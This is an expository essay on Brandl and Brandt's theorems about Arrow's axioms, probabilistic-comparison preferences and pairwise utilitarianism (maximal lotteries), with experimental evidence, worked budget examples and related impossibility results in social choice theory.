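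With three alternatives, most of the proof still works. There is only one preference for each strict ranking, with φ(*a*, *b*) = φ(*b*, *c*) = 1 and φ(*a*, *c*) = λ, where λ is the same for everyone. But without a fourth alternative, λ need not be 1. IIA now matters only for pairs, and a person's preferences over lotteries between two alternatives depend only on which one they prefer.

Brandl and Brandt state that with *n* people, adding these utilities satisfies the axioms if λ lies between 1 and 1 + 1/*n*. This seems to overlook ties. Suppose one person ranks the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, and anyone else is indifferent. The sum for *a* against *b* is 1 − λ. If the second person switches to *b*, *a*, *c*, the sum becomes 0, although nobody's preference between *a* and *b* has changed. At least with two people, we can repair the rule by making the collective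 indifferent between *a* and each of the others in profiles like the first one, while it still prefers *b* to *c*, so the theorem does need its fourth alternative.

The theorem also needs the collective preference to be continuous and convex. If the collective preference only had to have a best option in every feasible set, the collective could prefer *p* to *q* whenever someone does and nobody prefers *q*. This rule is anonymous and satisfies both axioms for all complete and transitive individual preferences, but it doesn't rank two options when people disagree about them. Whether the theorem also needs symmetry is an open question.

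### Two levels of utility and approval voting

Expected-utility preferences and PC preferences coincide when a person sorts the alternatives into two classes, good and bad, with utilities of 1 and 0. Both then rank lotteries by the probability of getting a good alternative. Brandl and Brandt prove separately that this is the only case in which an anonymous Arrovian rule can exist if the collective preference must also be an expected-utility preference. This result requires only the first three richness conditions and no minimum number of alternatives.

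The reason is essentially the one Arrow gave for two people in 1950. Once the domain allows three levels of utility, a disagreement between two people must result in a tie, as before, and transitivity then forces a tie between two alternatives that both people rank the same way.

With two levels, adding utilities no longer conflicts with IIA. Someone's utilities for *a* and *b* differ by either 0 or 1, and their preference between *a* and *b* determines which, so their opinion of *c* cannot affect the difference. If there are at least four alternatives, and people may divide any four of them into two classes in any way, every Arrovian rule adds up the utilities with fixed positive weights. Anonymity makes the weights equal, and the result is approval voting. An alternative's score is the number of people who approve of it, and a lottery's score is the average score of its alternatives.

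The difference between the scores of *a* and *b* is also the majority margin between them, because people who approve of both or neither don't affect the difference. Approval voting therefore agrees with majority rule in this domain, and majority rule has no cycles. Brandl and Brandt point out that François Maniquet and Philippe Mongin proved a similar result in 2015 for alternatives without lotteries. But allowing only two levels of preference is a severe restriction. It may work for choosing a meeting time, when each person is either free or busy, but it excludes Condorcet's three voters, each of whom distinguishes a first, second and third choice.

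### Do people compare lotteries this way?

Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, derived PC preferences from axioms about one person's choices alone. Three of the axioms (solvability, convexity and symmetry) are standard. The fourth, fanning-in, concerns how a person trades off the best alternative against the worst.

Suppose someone has PC preferences and ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*. If they have *b* for certain, they will accept a one-point increase in the percentage chance of *c* in return for a one-point increase in the chance of *a*. If they have an even chance of *b* and *c*, they want two points of *a* for each point of *c*. If they have an even chance of *a* and *b*, they will accept two points of *c* for each point of *a*. So the better their prospects, the more willing they are to risk the worst outcome, whereas under expected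 utility the trade-off is constant. Brandl and Brandt report that Blavatskyy cites extensive experimental evidence for this pattern.

PC preferences also never favour a lottery that is worse whatever the person's utilities. *Dominance and transitivity* (2023) points out that models of this type can violate transitivity but must respect dominance.

Brandl and Brandt also write that Butler and Pogrebna found significant evidence for PC preferences. The numbers do not support this. Butler and Pogrebna designed 11 sets of three lotteries, most of them inspired by Steinhaus and Trybula's paradox, and asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose between the lotteries in each set, two at a time. The students made every choice twice, and each received the outcome of one decision, drawn at random, in cash. The set that produced the most cycles consisted of these lotteries, each with three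 equally likely prizes:

- *X* pays £15, £15 or £3.
- *Y* pays £10 in every case.
- *Z* pays £27, £5 or £5.

*X* is likely to beat *Y*, *Y* is likely to beat *Z*, and *Z* is slightly more likely than not to beat *X*. The next table compares these probabilities with what the students chose.

| Choice | More likely winner | Probability that it wins | Share of choices in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
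| *X* or *Y* | *X* | 2/3 | 28.5% |
| *Y* or *Z* | *Y* | 2/3 | 35.5% |
| *Z* or *X* | *Z* | 5/9 | 27% |

In all three cases, a clear majority chose the lottery that was less likely to win. About 59 per cent of the students' answers for this set were cyclic, but most of the cycles ran opposite to the direction PC preferences imply. On average, 26.5 per cent of the answers were cyclic, excluding a control set in which cycles were rare. Butler and Pogrebna put the ratio of opposite cycles to predicted ones at 19 to 7.

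A student who answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so the average alone doesn't prove much. The repeated cycles are stronger evidence. With *X*, *Y* and *Z*, 26 of the 100 students gave the opposite of the predicted cycle both times, and nobody gave the predicted cycle both times.

Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used the repeated answers to separate people's real preferences from their mistakes. He found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the 11 sets, all in the opposite direction to the one predicted. For *X*, *Y* and *Z*, he estimated that 51 per cent of the students really had the opposite cycle. The best evidence for the predicted cycle came from another set, where seven students repeated it. He concluded that the data contradict transitive theories and also the theory that people choose the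 most probable winner.

Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that this reanalysis generally supported the original findings, and that he and Pogrebna had not committed to a direction for the cycles. This is fair, since their paper was about whether cycles occur at all. They had also given the riskiest lottery in most sets the highest average prize, and warned that the cycles might run either way. A different design might find more of the predicted cycles, but average prizes would not influence someone who always chose the lottery more likely to win.

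*Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) reports a later experiment with the same kind of lotteries, in which 22 people faced each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time, but most people's data were consistent with transitivity.

Cycles in the opposite direction fit regret theory, in which a large difference between two prizes counts for more than its proportional share. SSB utility can represent this, as in the earlier example. PC preferences instead give large differences no more weight than small ones. So the experiments give some support to SSB utility, but they count against the particular form of it that Arrow's axioms allow under Theorem 1.

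Even SSB utility may be too simple. Butler and Pogrebna also asked the students to rank all three lotteries in each set. Students who had chosen the riskiest lottery over the certain one ranked the two in the same order only 47 per cent of the time, whereas they were consistent 68 per cent of the time when they faced the same choice again. Their preference between two lotteries evidently depended on whether the third was there, which no fixed preference over lotteries can explain.

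### The objection from ignored stakes

An example is enough to show the main objection to PC preferences. Suppose *a* is a holiday by the sea, *b* is the same holiday with a worse view, and *c* is a fatal accident. A person with PC preferences prefers a 51 per cent chance of *a* and a 49 per cent chance of *c* to having *b* for certain, because φ is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. They would make the same choice if *c* were a holiday with no view at all. If the chance of *a* fell to 49 per cent, they would choose *b* however wonderful *a* was. Hardly anyone would defend this as a general way of making decisions.

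The same problem arises for a group in the earlier example, where two people rank *a*, *b* and *c* in opposite orders but both have a utility of 0.9 for the compromise *b*. The majority margins are all zero, so under pairwise utilitarianism the collective is indifferent between *b* and a coin toss between *a* and *c*, even though both people would much rather have *b*. The rule formally respects Pareto optimality, but only because, under the individual preferences it allows, both people are indifferent between *b* and the coin toss.

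Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that the resulting form of utilitarianism is restrictive, and explain that Arrow's axioms exclude intensities of individual preference. This is a good answer to someone who accepts the axioms and wants a rule that accounts for stakes. By Theorem 1, no anonymous rule that satisfies the axioms can do that if the domain is rich and collective preferences are continuous, convex and symmetric.

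But the theorem can also be used to argue against the axioms. If some people do care about stakes, no acceptable rule exists for a group that may include them, so Arrow's problem returns and we have to decide which axiom to give up. Pareto optimality and anonymity are hard to fault in the example of the two people who both like *b*, so IIA is the obvious candidate.

IIA is plausible when only *a* and *b* are available. One person prefers *a*, the other prefers *b*, and nothing about their preferences between those two shows who cares more, so a tie is reasonable. When *c* is also available, each person's preferences over lotteries show that they consider *b* almost as good as their favourite, and this information concerns only feasible options. But a single collective preference has to cover both situations, so IIA requires *a* and *b* to be tied in the second as well, where there is no longer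 a good reason for a tie.

One could avoid this by choosing from each feasible set separately, using only the utilities that people's preferences over that set reveal. Relative utilitarianism, with each person's utilities normalized over the feasible set, would choose *b* in the example. The drawback, as with the narrow Borda rule, is that the choices no longer follow from a single collective preference. Someone who considers this worse than ignoring stakes has a reason to keep the axioms and accept PC preferences.

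The strength of the objection also depends on what the group can find out. If people submit only rankings, these don't reveal the stakes, and a rule based on guesses about them may get them wrong. PC preferences are then a reasonable convention for comparing lotteries, and the theorem supports using them. If people can also say how they compare lotteries, and two of them report that they would hate the coin toss, ignoring their answers to satisfy IIA is hard to justify.

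## The second theorem of 2020: one anonymous rule remains

Theorem 1 restricts the preferences people may have if any anonymous rule is to satisfy Arrow's axioms. Theorem 2 of the same article identifies the rules that satisfy them. If everyone has PC preferences, the only rules that satisfy Pareto optimality and IIA are those that add up people's PC utilities, possibly weighting some people more than others. Anonymity makes the weights equal, which leaves one rule.

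### The theorem and its corollary

The theorem assumes at least five alternatives and a rich domain that contains only PC preferences. The collective may have any preference that SSB utility can represent. For every Arrovian rule there are then positive weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ such that the collective prefers *p* to *q* exactly when

*w*₁φ₁(*p*, *q*) + … + *w*ₙφₙ(*p*, *q*) > 0.

As before, φ₁(*p*, *q*) is the probability that *p* gives person 1 the better alternative, minus the probability that *q* does. The weights don't depend on people's preferences. If two people had different weights and disagreed about *a* and *b* while everyone else was indifferent, swapping their preferences would reverse the collective preference. This would violate anonymity, so the weights must be equal.

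The rule with equal weights is pairwise utilitarianism, which compares lotteries by their expected majority margin and so agrees with majority rule on the alternatives themselves. As a corollary of the two theorems, Brandl and Brandt show that with at least five alternatives and a rich domain, an anonymous rule is Arrovian if and only if it is pairwise utilitarianism and everyone has PC preferences. In 2008, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin had used Arrow's axioms to argue for majority rule where a Condorcet winner always exists. The corollary also covers profiles in which majorities form a cycle.

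One can read the rule as a random experiment that draws one alternative from *p*, another from *q*, and one person from the group. The collective prefers *p* if this person is more likely to prefer the alternative from *p* than the one from *q*. With unequal weights, each person's chance of being drawn is proportional to their weight. The draw is only a way to compare two lotteries, so the person drawn does not choose the outcome, unlike in random dictatorship.

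Even very unequal weights do not create a dictator over lotteries. Suppose three people have weights of 3, 1 and 1. The collective then follows any strict preference person 1 has between two alternatives. But suppose person 1 ranks *a* over *b* over *c*, and the other two rank *b* first. Person 1 prefers the lottery 0.51*a* + 0.49*c* to *b*, with a PC utility of only 0.02. The weighted sum is 3 × 0.02 − 2 = −1.94, so the collective prefers *b*.

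### Why these sums satisfy IIA

Adding expected utilities violated IIA in an earlier example, where raising person 1's utility for *b* from 0 to ½ changed the social ranking of *a* and *b* to match person 2's.

PC utilities do not allow this. Before the change, person 1 prefers *a* to *b* and *c* and is indifferent between *b* and *c*. Afterward, person 1 ranks *a* over *b* over *c*. In both cases φ₁(*a*, *b*) is 1 and person 2's utility for the pair is −1, so *a* and *b* tie.

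A person's preferences over the lotteries on a set of alternatives determine their PC utilities on that set, because the utility for each pair of alternatives is 1, −1 or 0. So the sum of people's PC utilities on that set cannot depend on anything outside it. Under expected utility, the same preferences do not determine the unit of the person's utilities. Relative utilitarianism sets the unit using the person's best and worst alternatives, which may lie outside the set.

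### Why nothing else satisfies both axioms

For the converse, we start with any Arrovian rule. Its collective SSB function assigns a number to each pair of alternatives. The proof first shows that this number depends only on which of the two each person prefers, and then that each person makes a fixed contribution to it.

Numbers from different profiles are hard to compare because multiplying a whole SSB function by any positive factor leaves the preference unchanged. The proof avoids this problem by adding an alternative that everyone ranks last. Suppose everyone prefers both *a* and *b* to *c*, and let *x* be the added alternative. Everyone then ranks *a* over *c* over *x*, so they all compare lotteries over these three in the same way. By Pareto optimality the collective does too, and it must assign the same number to *a* against *c* as to *c* against *x*. By the same argument, it assigns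 the same number to *b* against *c* as to *c* against *x*. The numbers for *a* against *c* and for *b* against *c* are therefore equal, and by IIA they remain equal when we remove *x*.

We can thus use an alternative *e* that everyone ranks last to define a unit of measurement, the number for *a* against *e*. In this unit, the number for *a* against *b* depends only on how people compare *a* and *b*, by IIA. It also does not depend on the names of the alternatives. To see this, suppose some people rank *a* over *b* over *c* over *d*, others have the reverse ranking, and the rest are indifferent. As in the proof of Theorem 1, the collective preference must then be the first group's preference, its reverse or complete indifference. In all three cases, the number for *a* against *b* equals the number for *c* against *d*.

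It remains to find how large the number is for each division of the group. With three people and anonymity, we need only compare a unanimous preference with a two-to-one majority. Consider these rankings:

- person 1 ranks *x*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *y*;
- person 2 ranks *b*, *y*, *c*, *x*, *a*;
- person 3 ranks *c*, *x*, *a*, *y*, *b*.

The lotteries ½*x* + ½*y* and ⅓*a* + ⅓*b* + ⅓*c* give six equally likely pairs of alternatives, and each person prefers the first lottery's alternative in exactly three of them. Person 1, for example, prefers *x* to all of *a*, *b* and *c*, and prefers all of them to *y*. All three people are therefore indifferent between the lotteries, and by Pareto optimality so is the collective. The next table gives the votes.

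| | against *a* | against *b* | against *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 3–0 | 2–1 | 1–2 |
| *y* | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |

The six collective numbers must add up to zero. There is one unanimous win, one two-to-one win and four two-to-one losses, so a unanimous preference must count exactly three times as much as a two-to-one majority, which is the ratio of their margins, 3 to 1. A rule that counted only which side won each vote would violate Pareto optimality here, and so would one that cubed the margins.

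Brandl and Brandt use the same three rankings for groups of any size, without anonymity, to show that the weight of two groups together is the sum of their weights. A similar profile with ties shows that people who are indifferent count halfway between supporters and opponents. No weight can be zero or negative. If some were, exactly the people with such weights could prefer *a* to *b* while everyone else was indifferent. Pareto optimality would then require a collective preference for *a*, but the weighted sum would not be positive.

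### The budget example in full

The 100 delegates who illustrated maximal lotteries earlier are dividing a nation's tax budget among four departments. Four parties have each made a proposal.

| | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Transportation | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Health | 20% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Military | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Twenty-five delegates rank the proposals *ABCD*, 20 rank them *BACD*, 45 rank them *CADB* and 10 rank them *DBCA*. The margin of *A* over *B*, for example, is (25 + 45) − (20 + 10) = 40. Each row below shows how a proposal does against the others.

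| | against *A* | against *B* | against *C* | against *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0 | 40 | −10 | 80 |
| *B* | −40 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| *C* | 10 | −10 | 0 | 80 |
| *D* | −80 | 10 | −80 | 0 |

*A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C*, and *C* beats *A*. *D* loses heavily to *A* and *C* but narrowly beats *B*. Every proposal loses to at least one other, so a majority could overturn any of them.

The maximal lottery found earlier was ⅙*A* + ⅙*B* + ⅔*C*. Its expected margins are

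- against *A*: ⅙ × 0 + ⅙ × (−40) + ⅔ × 10 = 0;
- against *B*: ⅙ × 40 + ⅙ × 0 + ⅔ × (−10) = 0;
- against *C*: ⅙ × (−10) + ⅙ × 10 + ⅔ × 0 = 0;
- against *D*: ⅙ × 80 + ⅙ × (−10) + ⅔ × 80 = 65.

The mixture therefore ties with *A*, *B* and *C* and beats *D*. Its expected margin against any other mixture is 65 times that mixture's share of *D*, so the collective prefers no other mixture to it. It is the only best mixture, because two best mixtures would tie with each other. A second one therefore could not contain any *D*, and among mixtures of *A*, *B* and *C*, only the one with these shares ties with all three. The resulting budget gives 25 per cent to education, 26.7 per cent to transportation, 30 per cent to health and 18.3 per cent to the military.

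The tie with *A* is a sum over delegates who disagree strongly:

| Delegates | Ranking | Share of the mixture they prefer to *A* | Share they like less than *A* | PC utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | *ABCD* | 0 | 5/6 | −5/6 |
| 20 | *BACD* | 1/6 | 2/3 | −1/2 |
| 45 | *CADB* | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 10 | *DBCA* | 5/6 | 0 | 5/6 |

In a simple vote, the mixture would beat *A* by 55 to 45. But the 25 delegates who rank *A* first lose more than most of the 55 gain. Multiplying each PC utility by the number of delegates and adding the results gives zero.

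The example also illustrates Pareto optimality over mixtures. Three of the four groups are indifferent between *C* and ½*A* + ½*D*, because they rank one of *A* and *D* above *C* and the other below it. The fourth group, the 45 delegates who rank *C* first, prefers *C*. Pareto optimality therefore requires the collective to prefer *C*, and it does, by 45.

### What the Borda rule does with the same margins

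The Borda rule gives *A* 205 points, *C* 190, *B* 130 and *D* 75, so it picks *A*. These scores depend only on the margins, because a proposal's score is always 150 plus half the sum of the margins in its row. The row sums are 110 for *A*, 80 for *C*, −40 for *B* and −150 for *D*.

So both rules use the same margins, but the Borda rule compares every proposal with the equal mixture of all four, whereas pairwise utilitarianism compares any two options directly. *A* leads *C* in the Borda ranking because it beats *B* by 40 while *C* loses to *B* by 10. In a direct comparison, *C* beats *A*. If the 45 delegates in the third group moved *B* from last place to second, *A* would fall to 160 points and *C* would stay at 190, so their Borda ranking would reverse although nobody had changed their mind about those two. Under pairwise utilitarianism, *C* would still beat *A* by 10.

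Brandl and Brandt write that their rule reconciles Borda's view of voting with Condorcet's, since it adds up scores but also respects majority rule between alternatives. But a large margin can change the best mixture in an unwelcome way. Suppose 15 of the 25 delegates in the first group had ranked *B* above *A*. *A* would then have beaten *B* by only 10, and *A*, *B* and *C* would each have received a share of one third. By ranking *A* first instead, these 15 delegates halve *A*'s share and double that of *C*, their third choice. Someone who sees *A*'s clear win over *B* as a reason to choose *A* will find the Borda rule more sensible here, but must accept that *B* can affect the comparison of *A* with *C*.

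### How far the uniqueness goes

The corollary identifies one way of comparing lotteries, but several lotteries may still tie for best. For example, if two people have opposite rankings, every margin is zero and every lottery is best. According to *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), tables of margins with more than one maximal lottery are negligibly rare, and there is always exactly one maximal lottery if the number of voters is odd and nobody's ranking contains ties.

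The rule is no longer unique with four alternatives. In Brandl and Brandt's counterexample, two people rank the alternatives *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, one ranks them *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*, and one ranks them *d*, *c*, *a*, *b*. Among the remaining people, every PC preference other than complete indifference occurs exactly once. There are six pairs and three possible values for each, so this requires 3⁶ − 1 = 728 more people. Their preferences cancel out because each occurs together with its reverse. The first four people produce margins of 4 for *a* over *b* and 2 for *c* over *d*, and all other margins are zero.

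Another rule could agree with pairwise utilitarianism in every other profile, but in this one have the collective value *a* over *b* exactly as much as *c* over *d*. The collective would then be indifferent, for example, between ½*a* + ½*d* and ½*b* + ½*c*, whereas under pairwise utilitarianism it prefers the first. Pareto optimality allows this change, because for any two different lotteries somebody prefers the first and somebody else the second. IIA also allows it, because it connects this profile with others only through sets of at most three alternatives, and no such set contains all of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The axioms therefore do not constrain how the two margins compare. The rule can make the same exception whenever these people exchange preferences, so adding anonymity does not restore uniqueness.

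A fifth alternative that everyone ranks last would make the two margins comparable, as in the proof. Strictly, then, the theorem covers the budget example only if the delegates might have considered another proposal. This is a modest requirement, since IIA concerns all the alternatives that might come up, not only those actually proposed. The exception is also contrived, but it shows that deriving the sum from the axioms relies on comparisons across many hypothetical profiles and not on the preferences a group actually has.

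No anonymous rule remains if the collective preference must itself be a PC preference. Suppose person 1 prefers *a* to both *b* and *c*, which they like equally, and person 2 likes *a* and *b* equally and prefers both to *c*. With equal weights, the collective numbers are 1 for *a* over *b*, 1 for *b* over *c*, and 2 for *a* over *c*, but a PC preference would require all three to be the same size. Other positive weights also fail, because the number for *a* over *c* is always the sum of the other two. Arrow's axioms thus exclude intensities from individual preferences but require them in the collective preference. This is somewhat awkward when the members of a group are themselves groups, because a committee's collective preference is usually not allowed as an individual preference under the rule.

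The rule also fails a stronger version of IIA that applies to every convex set of lotteries, so the theorem depends on limiting IIA to sets that consist of all the lotteries over some of the alternatives. Short statements of the result can make it look more general than it is. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which applies the result to AI, lists continuity, convexity, symmetry and "other technical assumptions", but the restriction to PC preferences is substantial.

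It is not known whether Theorem 2 needs the symmetry axiom, and the same is true of Theorem 1. Without symmetry, the collective preference need not have an SSB function, and the proof then has no numbers to add up. Some related results do not need symmetry. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* shows that when people receive lotteries over indivisible objects and have continuous and convex preferences, there is always an assignment in which nobody prefers another person's lottery and no other assignment is strictly better for everyone. The proof gives people equal budgets of artificial money to buy probabilities. But an example with three people and three objects shows that, even with SSB preferences, such an assignment may not exist if we also require that no other assignment be better for some and worse for none. This suggests that the strict part of Pareto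 optimality, which Theorem 2 also uses, could be where difficulties arise, though the two problems are too different for one to settle the other.

### In what sense the rule is utilitarian

Pairwise utilitarianism adds up utilities and counts everyone equally. Its formula is the same kind as the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem. Brandl and Brandt place Theorem 2 between Harsanyi's theorem and Arrow's because it uses Arrow's axioms to reach Harsanyi's conclusion.

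For SSB utilities, IIA restores the weighted sum, which Harsanyi's assumptions do not guarantee. In the earlier counterexample with two people, Pareto optimality allowed collective numbers of 5 for *b* against *c*, 3 for *b* against *a*, and 1 for *c* against *a*. Under Theorem 2, the first number comes only from person 1, who likes *c* least, and the second only from person 2, who likes *a* least, so their weights would be 5 and 3. The third number would then have to be 3 − 5 = −2, not 1. With equal weights, the three numbers are 1, 1 and 0.

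IIA also keeps the weights the same in every profile, which Harsanyi's assumptions do not. For expected utility, *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) instead connects profiles with an axiom about merging groups, which makes each person's weight depend only on that person's own preference. Even with anonymity and a weak form of IIA added, relative utilitarianism is only one possible choice. With PC preferences, full IIA leaves no such choice.

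But each person contributes 1, −1 or 0 to the comparison of two alternatives, no matter how much is at stake for them, so the rule does not add up welfare. Brandl and Brandt concede that their rule is "no more 'utilitarian' than approval voting or Borda's rule", which also add up scores based on limited information. They reply that one could raise the same doubt about Harsanyi's sum or relative utilitarianism, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities merely record preferences over lotteries. This is a fair point about the word "utilitarian", but those utilities reflect what risks a person would take to get one alternative instead of another, while PC utilities reflect only how the person ranks the alternatives.

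Another difference is that utilitarians normally think each outcome contains some amount of welfare and the best outcome contains the most, whereas pairwise utilitarianism provides a sum for each pair of outcomes. In the budget example, no scores for *A*, *B* and *C* could reproduce those sums, because *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *C* beats *A*. The sums are differences between totals only in special cases, such as approval voting with two levels of utility. One could therefore accept every step of the theorem but regard the collective preference as a fair procedure for settling disagreements rather than a description of what is good for the group.

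A 2021 example by David Pearce shows how far such a procedure can depart from utilitarianism. A planner must choose between *x* and *y* for five children. Under *x*, four of them get 1001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under *y*, the four get 1000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four children prefer *x*, so pairwise utilitarianism favours it by a margin of 3.

Peitler and Schlag (2024) use this example in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* to argue for weakening IIA. They keep expected utility, anonymity and Pareto optimality, and they separate IIA from the assumption that the collective preference between two options stays the same when other options become unavailable. Weakening either condition just enough to avoid an impossibility leads to relative utilitarianism, provided there are at least 2*n* + 4 possible alternatives for *n* people. Each person's utilities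 then run from 0 to 1, over the feasible options if one keeps IIA and over all possible alternatives if one weakens it.

Only the second version saves the fifth child. When *x* and *y* are the only feasible options, each child has a utility of 1 for the one they prefer and 0 for the other, so *x* wins by 4 to 1. Saving the fifth child requires a wider scale that includes outcomes in which one of the other children dies. Suppose that, on this scale, each of the first four has a utility of 1 for *x*, 0.999 for *y* and 0 for their own death, while the fifth has 0 for *x* and nearly 1 for *y*. The totals are then 4 for *x* and almost 5 for *y*. The wider scale captures how much each child has at stake only by using preferences about deaths that are not among the options, and IIA requires the planner to ignore those preferences.

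## What has to be divisible: probability, time or money

Theorem 2 departs from Arrow's theorem by making every mixture of the alternatives available and by allowing the collective preference to be cyclic. Neither change alone is enough to avoid Arrow's impossibility.

### Indivisible alternatives and weaker forms of transitivity

In 1972, Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein studied groups that must choose a single alternative but whose preferences need not be fully transitive. The milder way to relax transitivity is to require it only for strict preferences. The group may then be indifferent between *a* and *b*, and between *b* and *c*, and still prefer *a* to *c*.

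This replaces the dictator with an oligarchy, a group whose members each hold a veto. Suppose two blocs are decisive, meaning that each gets its way whenever its members agree. People in both blocs rank *a* over *b* over *c*, those only in the first rank *c* over *a* over *b*, those only in the second rank *b* over *c* over *a*, and everyone else ranks *c* over *b* over *a*. The first bloc makes *a* collectively better than *b*, and the second makes *b* better than *c*, so *a* is better than *c*. But only the people in both blocs prefer *a* to *c*, so they are decisive on every pair, as in the proof of Arrow's theorem. It follows that there is a smallest decisive bloc, contained in all the others. Each of its members has a veto, because any people who could overrule a member would form a decisive bloc without that member. Anonymity would put everyone in the oligarchy, and society could then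 prefer one alternative to another only if nobody objected.

The weaker option is to forbid only cycles. In Condorcet's example, two of the three people support each step of the cycle, so the third person must be able to block at least one step. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) reports a general result by Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein that if a rule without cycles satisfies Arrow's other axioms, and a single change of mind can break a tie, then someone has a veto over every pair.

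Without the condition on ties, whether avoiding cycles requires giving someone a veto depends on how many people and alternatives there are. For example, 100 people might rank three alternatives, with the group preferring one to another only if at least 67 people do. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the steps receive at most 200 votes in total, but a cycle would need 201. No individual has a veto, although any 34 people can block a decision. With 100 alternatives, the same calculation shows that cycles are ruled out only if decisions must be unanimous, which gives everyone a veto. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, proved that once alternatives outnumber people, someone can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. As the number of alternatives grows, the fraction of pairs that some individual can veto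 approaches 1. *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) obtains impossibilities without an assumption about numbers by considering vetoes held by groups, such as the 34 people in this example.

More alternatives mean more vetoes, and lotteries add infinitely many alternatives. Lotteries help only if the group also accepts cyclic preferences and relies on continuity and convexity to guarantee a best alternative.

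### Divisible goods and transitive preferences

We can also keep transitivity and make the outcomes divisible. Arrow assumed that people may rank the options in any order, but they often agree about divisible goods. Nearly everyone would rather have three hectares of park and three kilometres of cycle path than two of each. One might hope that such agreement leaves room for an acceptable rule.

Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1979 that it usually doesn't. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) explains the method they used. It starts with three options that people could rank in any order, such as 1 hectare of park and 4 kilometres of cycle path, 2 and 2, or 4 and 1. Arrow's theorem applies to these three options alone, so someone dictates over them. If two such triples share two options, they must have the same dictator,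 because two people who disagree about the shared pair can't both get their way. Chains of overlapping triples connect all the pairs that people can disagree about, so one person dictates over all of them. Everyone agrees on the remaining pairs, so the Pareto condition makes the social ranking match their shared preference.

Le Breton's 1986 impossibility for expected-utility preferences also uses this method, since people can rank three lotteries in any order if the lotteries don't lie on one line. Bossert and Weymark (2006), in *Social Choice*, list further cases, including policies with two or more dimensions, where each person wants the result to be as close as possible to an ideal point, and private goods, where each person cares only about their own consumption. They also report James Redekop's result that any part of such a domain that escapes the impossibility must severely limit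 how much people's preferences can differ.

The main exception is a choice along one dimension, such as a tax rate. Each person may have an ideal rate and like other rates less the further they are from it on either side. Someone with such single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle one of three rates last. Condorcet's three voters cannot all have preferences like this, because each alternative is last for one of them. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when everyone's preferences are single-peaked and the number of people is odd, majority rule is transitive and the median of their ideal rates wins. Brandl and Brandt quote the published version of Le Breton and Weymark's survey, from 2011, as concluding that economic restrictions offer no other satisfactory way to avoid Arrow's impossibility.

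Arrow's axioms are slightly easier to satisfy if a rule only has to choose from each feasible set. For example, Bossert and Weymark note that dividing goods equally and letting everyone trade at market prices satisfies the axioms, restated for choices, in economies where people exchange divisible goods. But this success is limited, because the axiom that connects choices from larger and smaller sets imposes no restriction there.

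With divisible outcomes and no transitivity, the two theorems of 2020 leave exactly one anonymous rule, provided that people have PC preferences.

### IIA for every set of mixtures

Even this rule depends on limiting IIA to sets that contain all the lotteries over some of the alternatives. A stronger version of IIA would apply to every convex set of lotteries, including the set of mixtures of two lotteries *p* and *q*. The collective preference between *p* and *q* would then have to depend only on which one each person prefers.

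Pairwise utilitarianism fails this test. Let *p* be ⅔*a* + ⅓*c* and *q* the equal lottery over *a*, *b* and *c*. With Condorcet's three voters, the collective is indifferent between *p* and *q*, because person 2 contributes 4/9 against *p* and the other two together contribute 4/9 in its favour. Suppose person 2, who ranked *b* over *c* over *a*, swaps *c* and *a*. This person still prefers *q* but now contributes only 2/9 against *p*, so the collective prefers *p*. The collective preference has changed even though each person's preferences over *p*, *q* and their mixtures are the same as before.

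No anonymous rule satisfies the strong version of IIA, since it implies the weaker one, and pairwise utilitarianism is the only anonymous rule that satisfies the weaker one. Brandl and Brandt consider the strong version too demanding because it ignores how lotteries are built up from alternatives. This seems right for probabilities. Someone comparing *p* with *q* has to think about *a* and *c*, so their ranking of those two is relevant. The objection is less convincing for money. If the law guarantees each department a minimum share, the feasible budgets form a convex set, but not the set of all mixtures of some proposals. The weaker IIA then doesn't restrict how preferences about unlawful budgets may affect the choice.

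### Probability: independent draws, judged in advance

The theorems describe a mixture only by its shares, and what divisibility requires depends on whether these are shares of probability, time or money.

When probability is what is divided, people must compare lotteries as if the draws were independent. Suppose a group will roll a die. Under one plan, a low roll gives *a*, a middle roll gives *b* and a high roll gives *c*. Under another, the same rolls give *b*, *c* and *a*. Someone who ranks *a* over *b* over *c* does better under the first plan for two-thirds of the rolls, and might therefore prefer it. But both plans give each alternative a probability of one third, so they count as the same lottery in the theorems. The group will carry out only one plan, so independence is a condition on how people think, which requires that they not compare what they got with what the same roll would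 have given them under the other plan.

People must also judge lotteries before the draw, and the problem returns after it. Once Condorcet's voters have drawn *a*, two of them would rather have *c*. If every alternative loses to some other by a majority, then whichever one is drawn, a majority will want to overturn the result. The lottery seems only to have postponed an indivisible choice that the group still cannot make.

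The usual reply is that we should judge fairness and stability before the draw. At that point, each of Condorcet's voters has the same chance of getting their first, second or third choice, which would not be true if the group simply picked *a*. The collective preference does not reflect this fairness, because it is indifferent between *a* and the equal lottery. Under pairwise utilitarianism, the lottery differs from *a* in its stability, since the collective prefers *c* to *a* but prefers no other option to the lottery.

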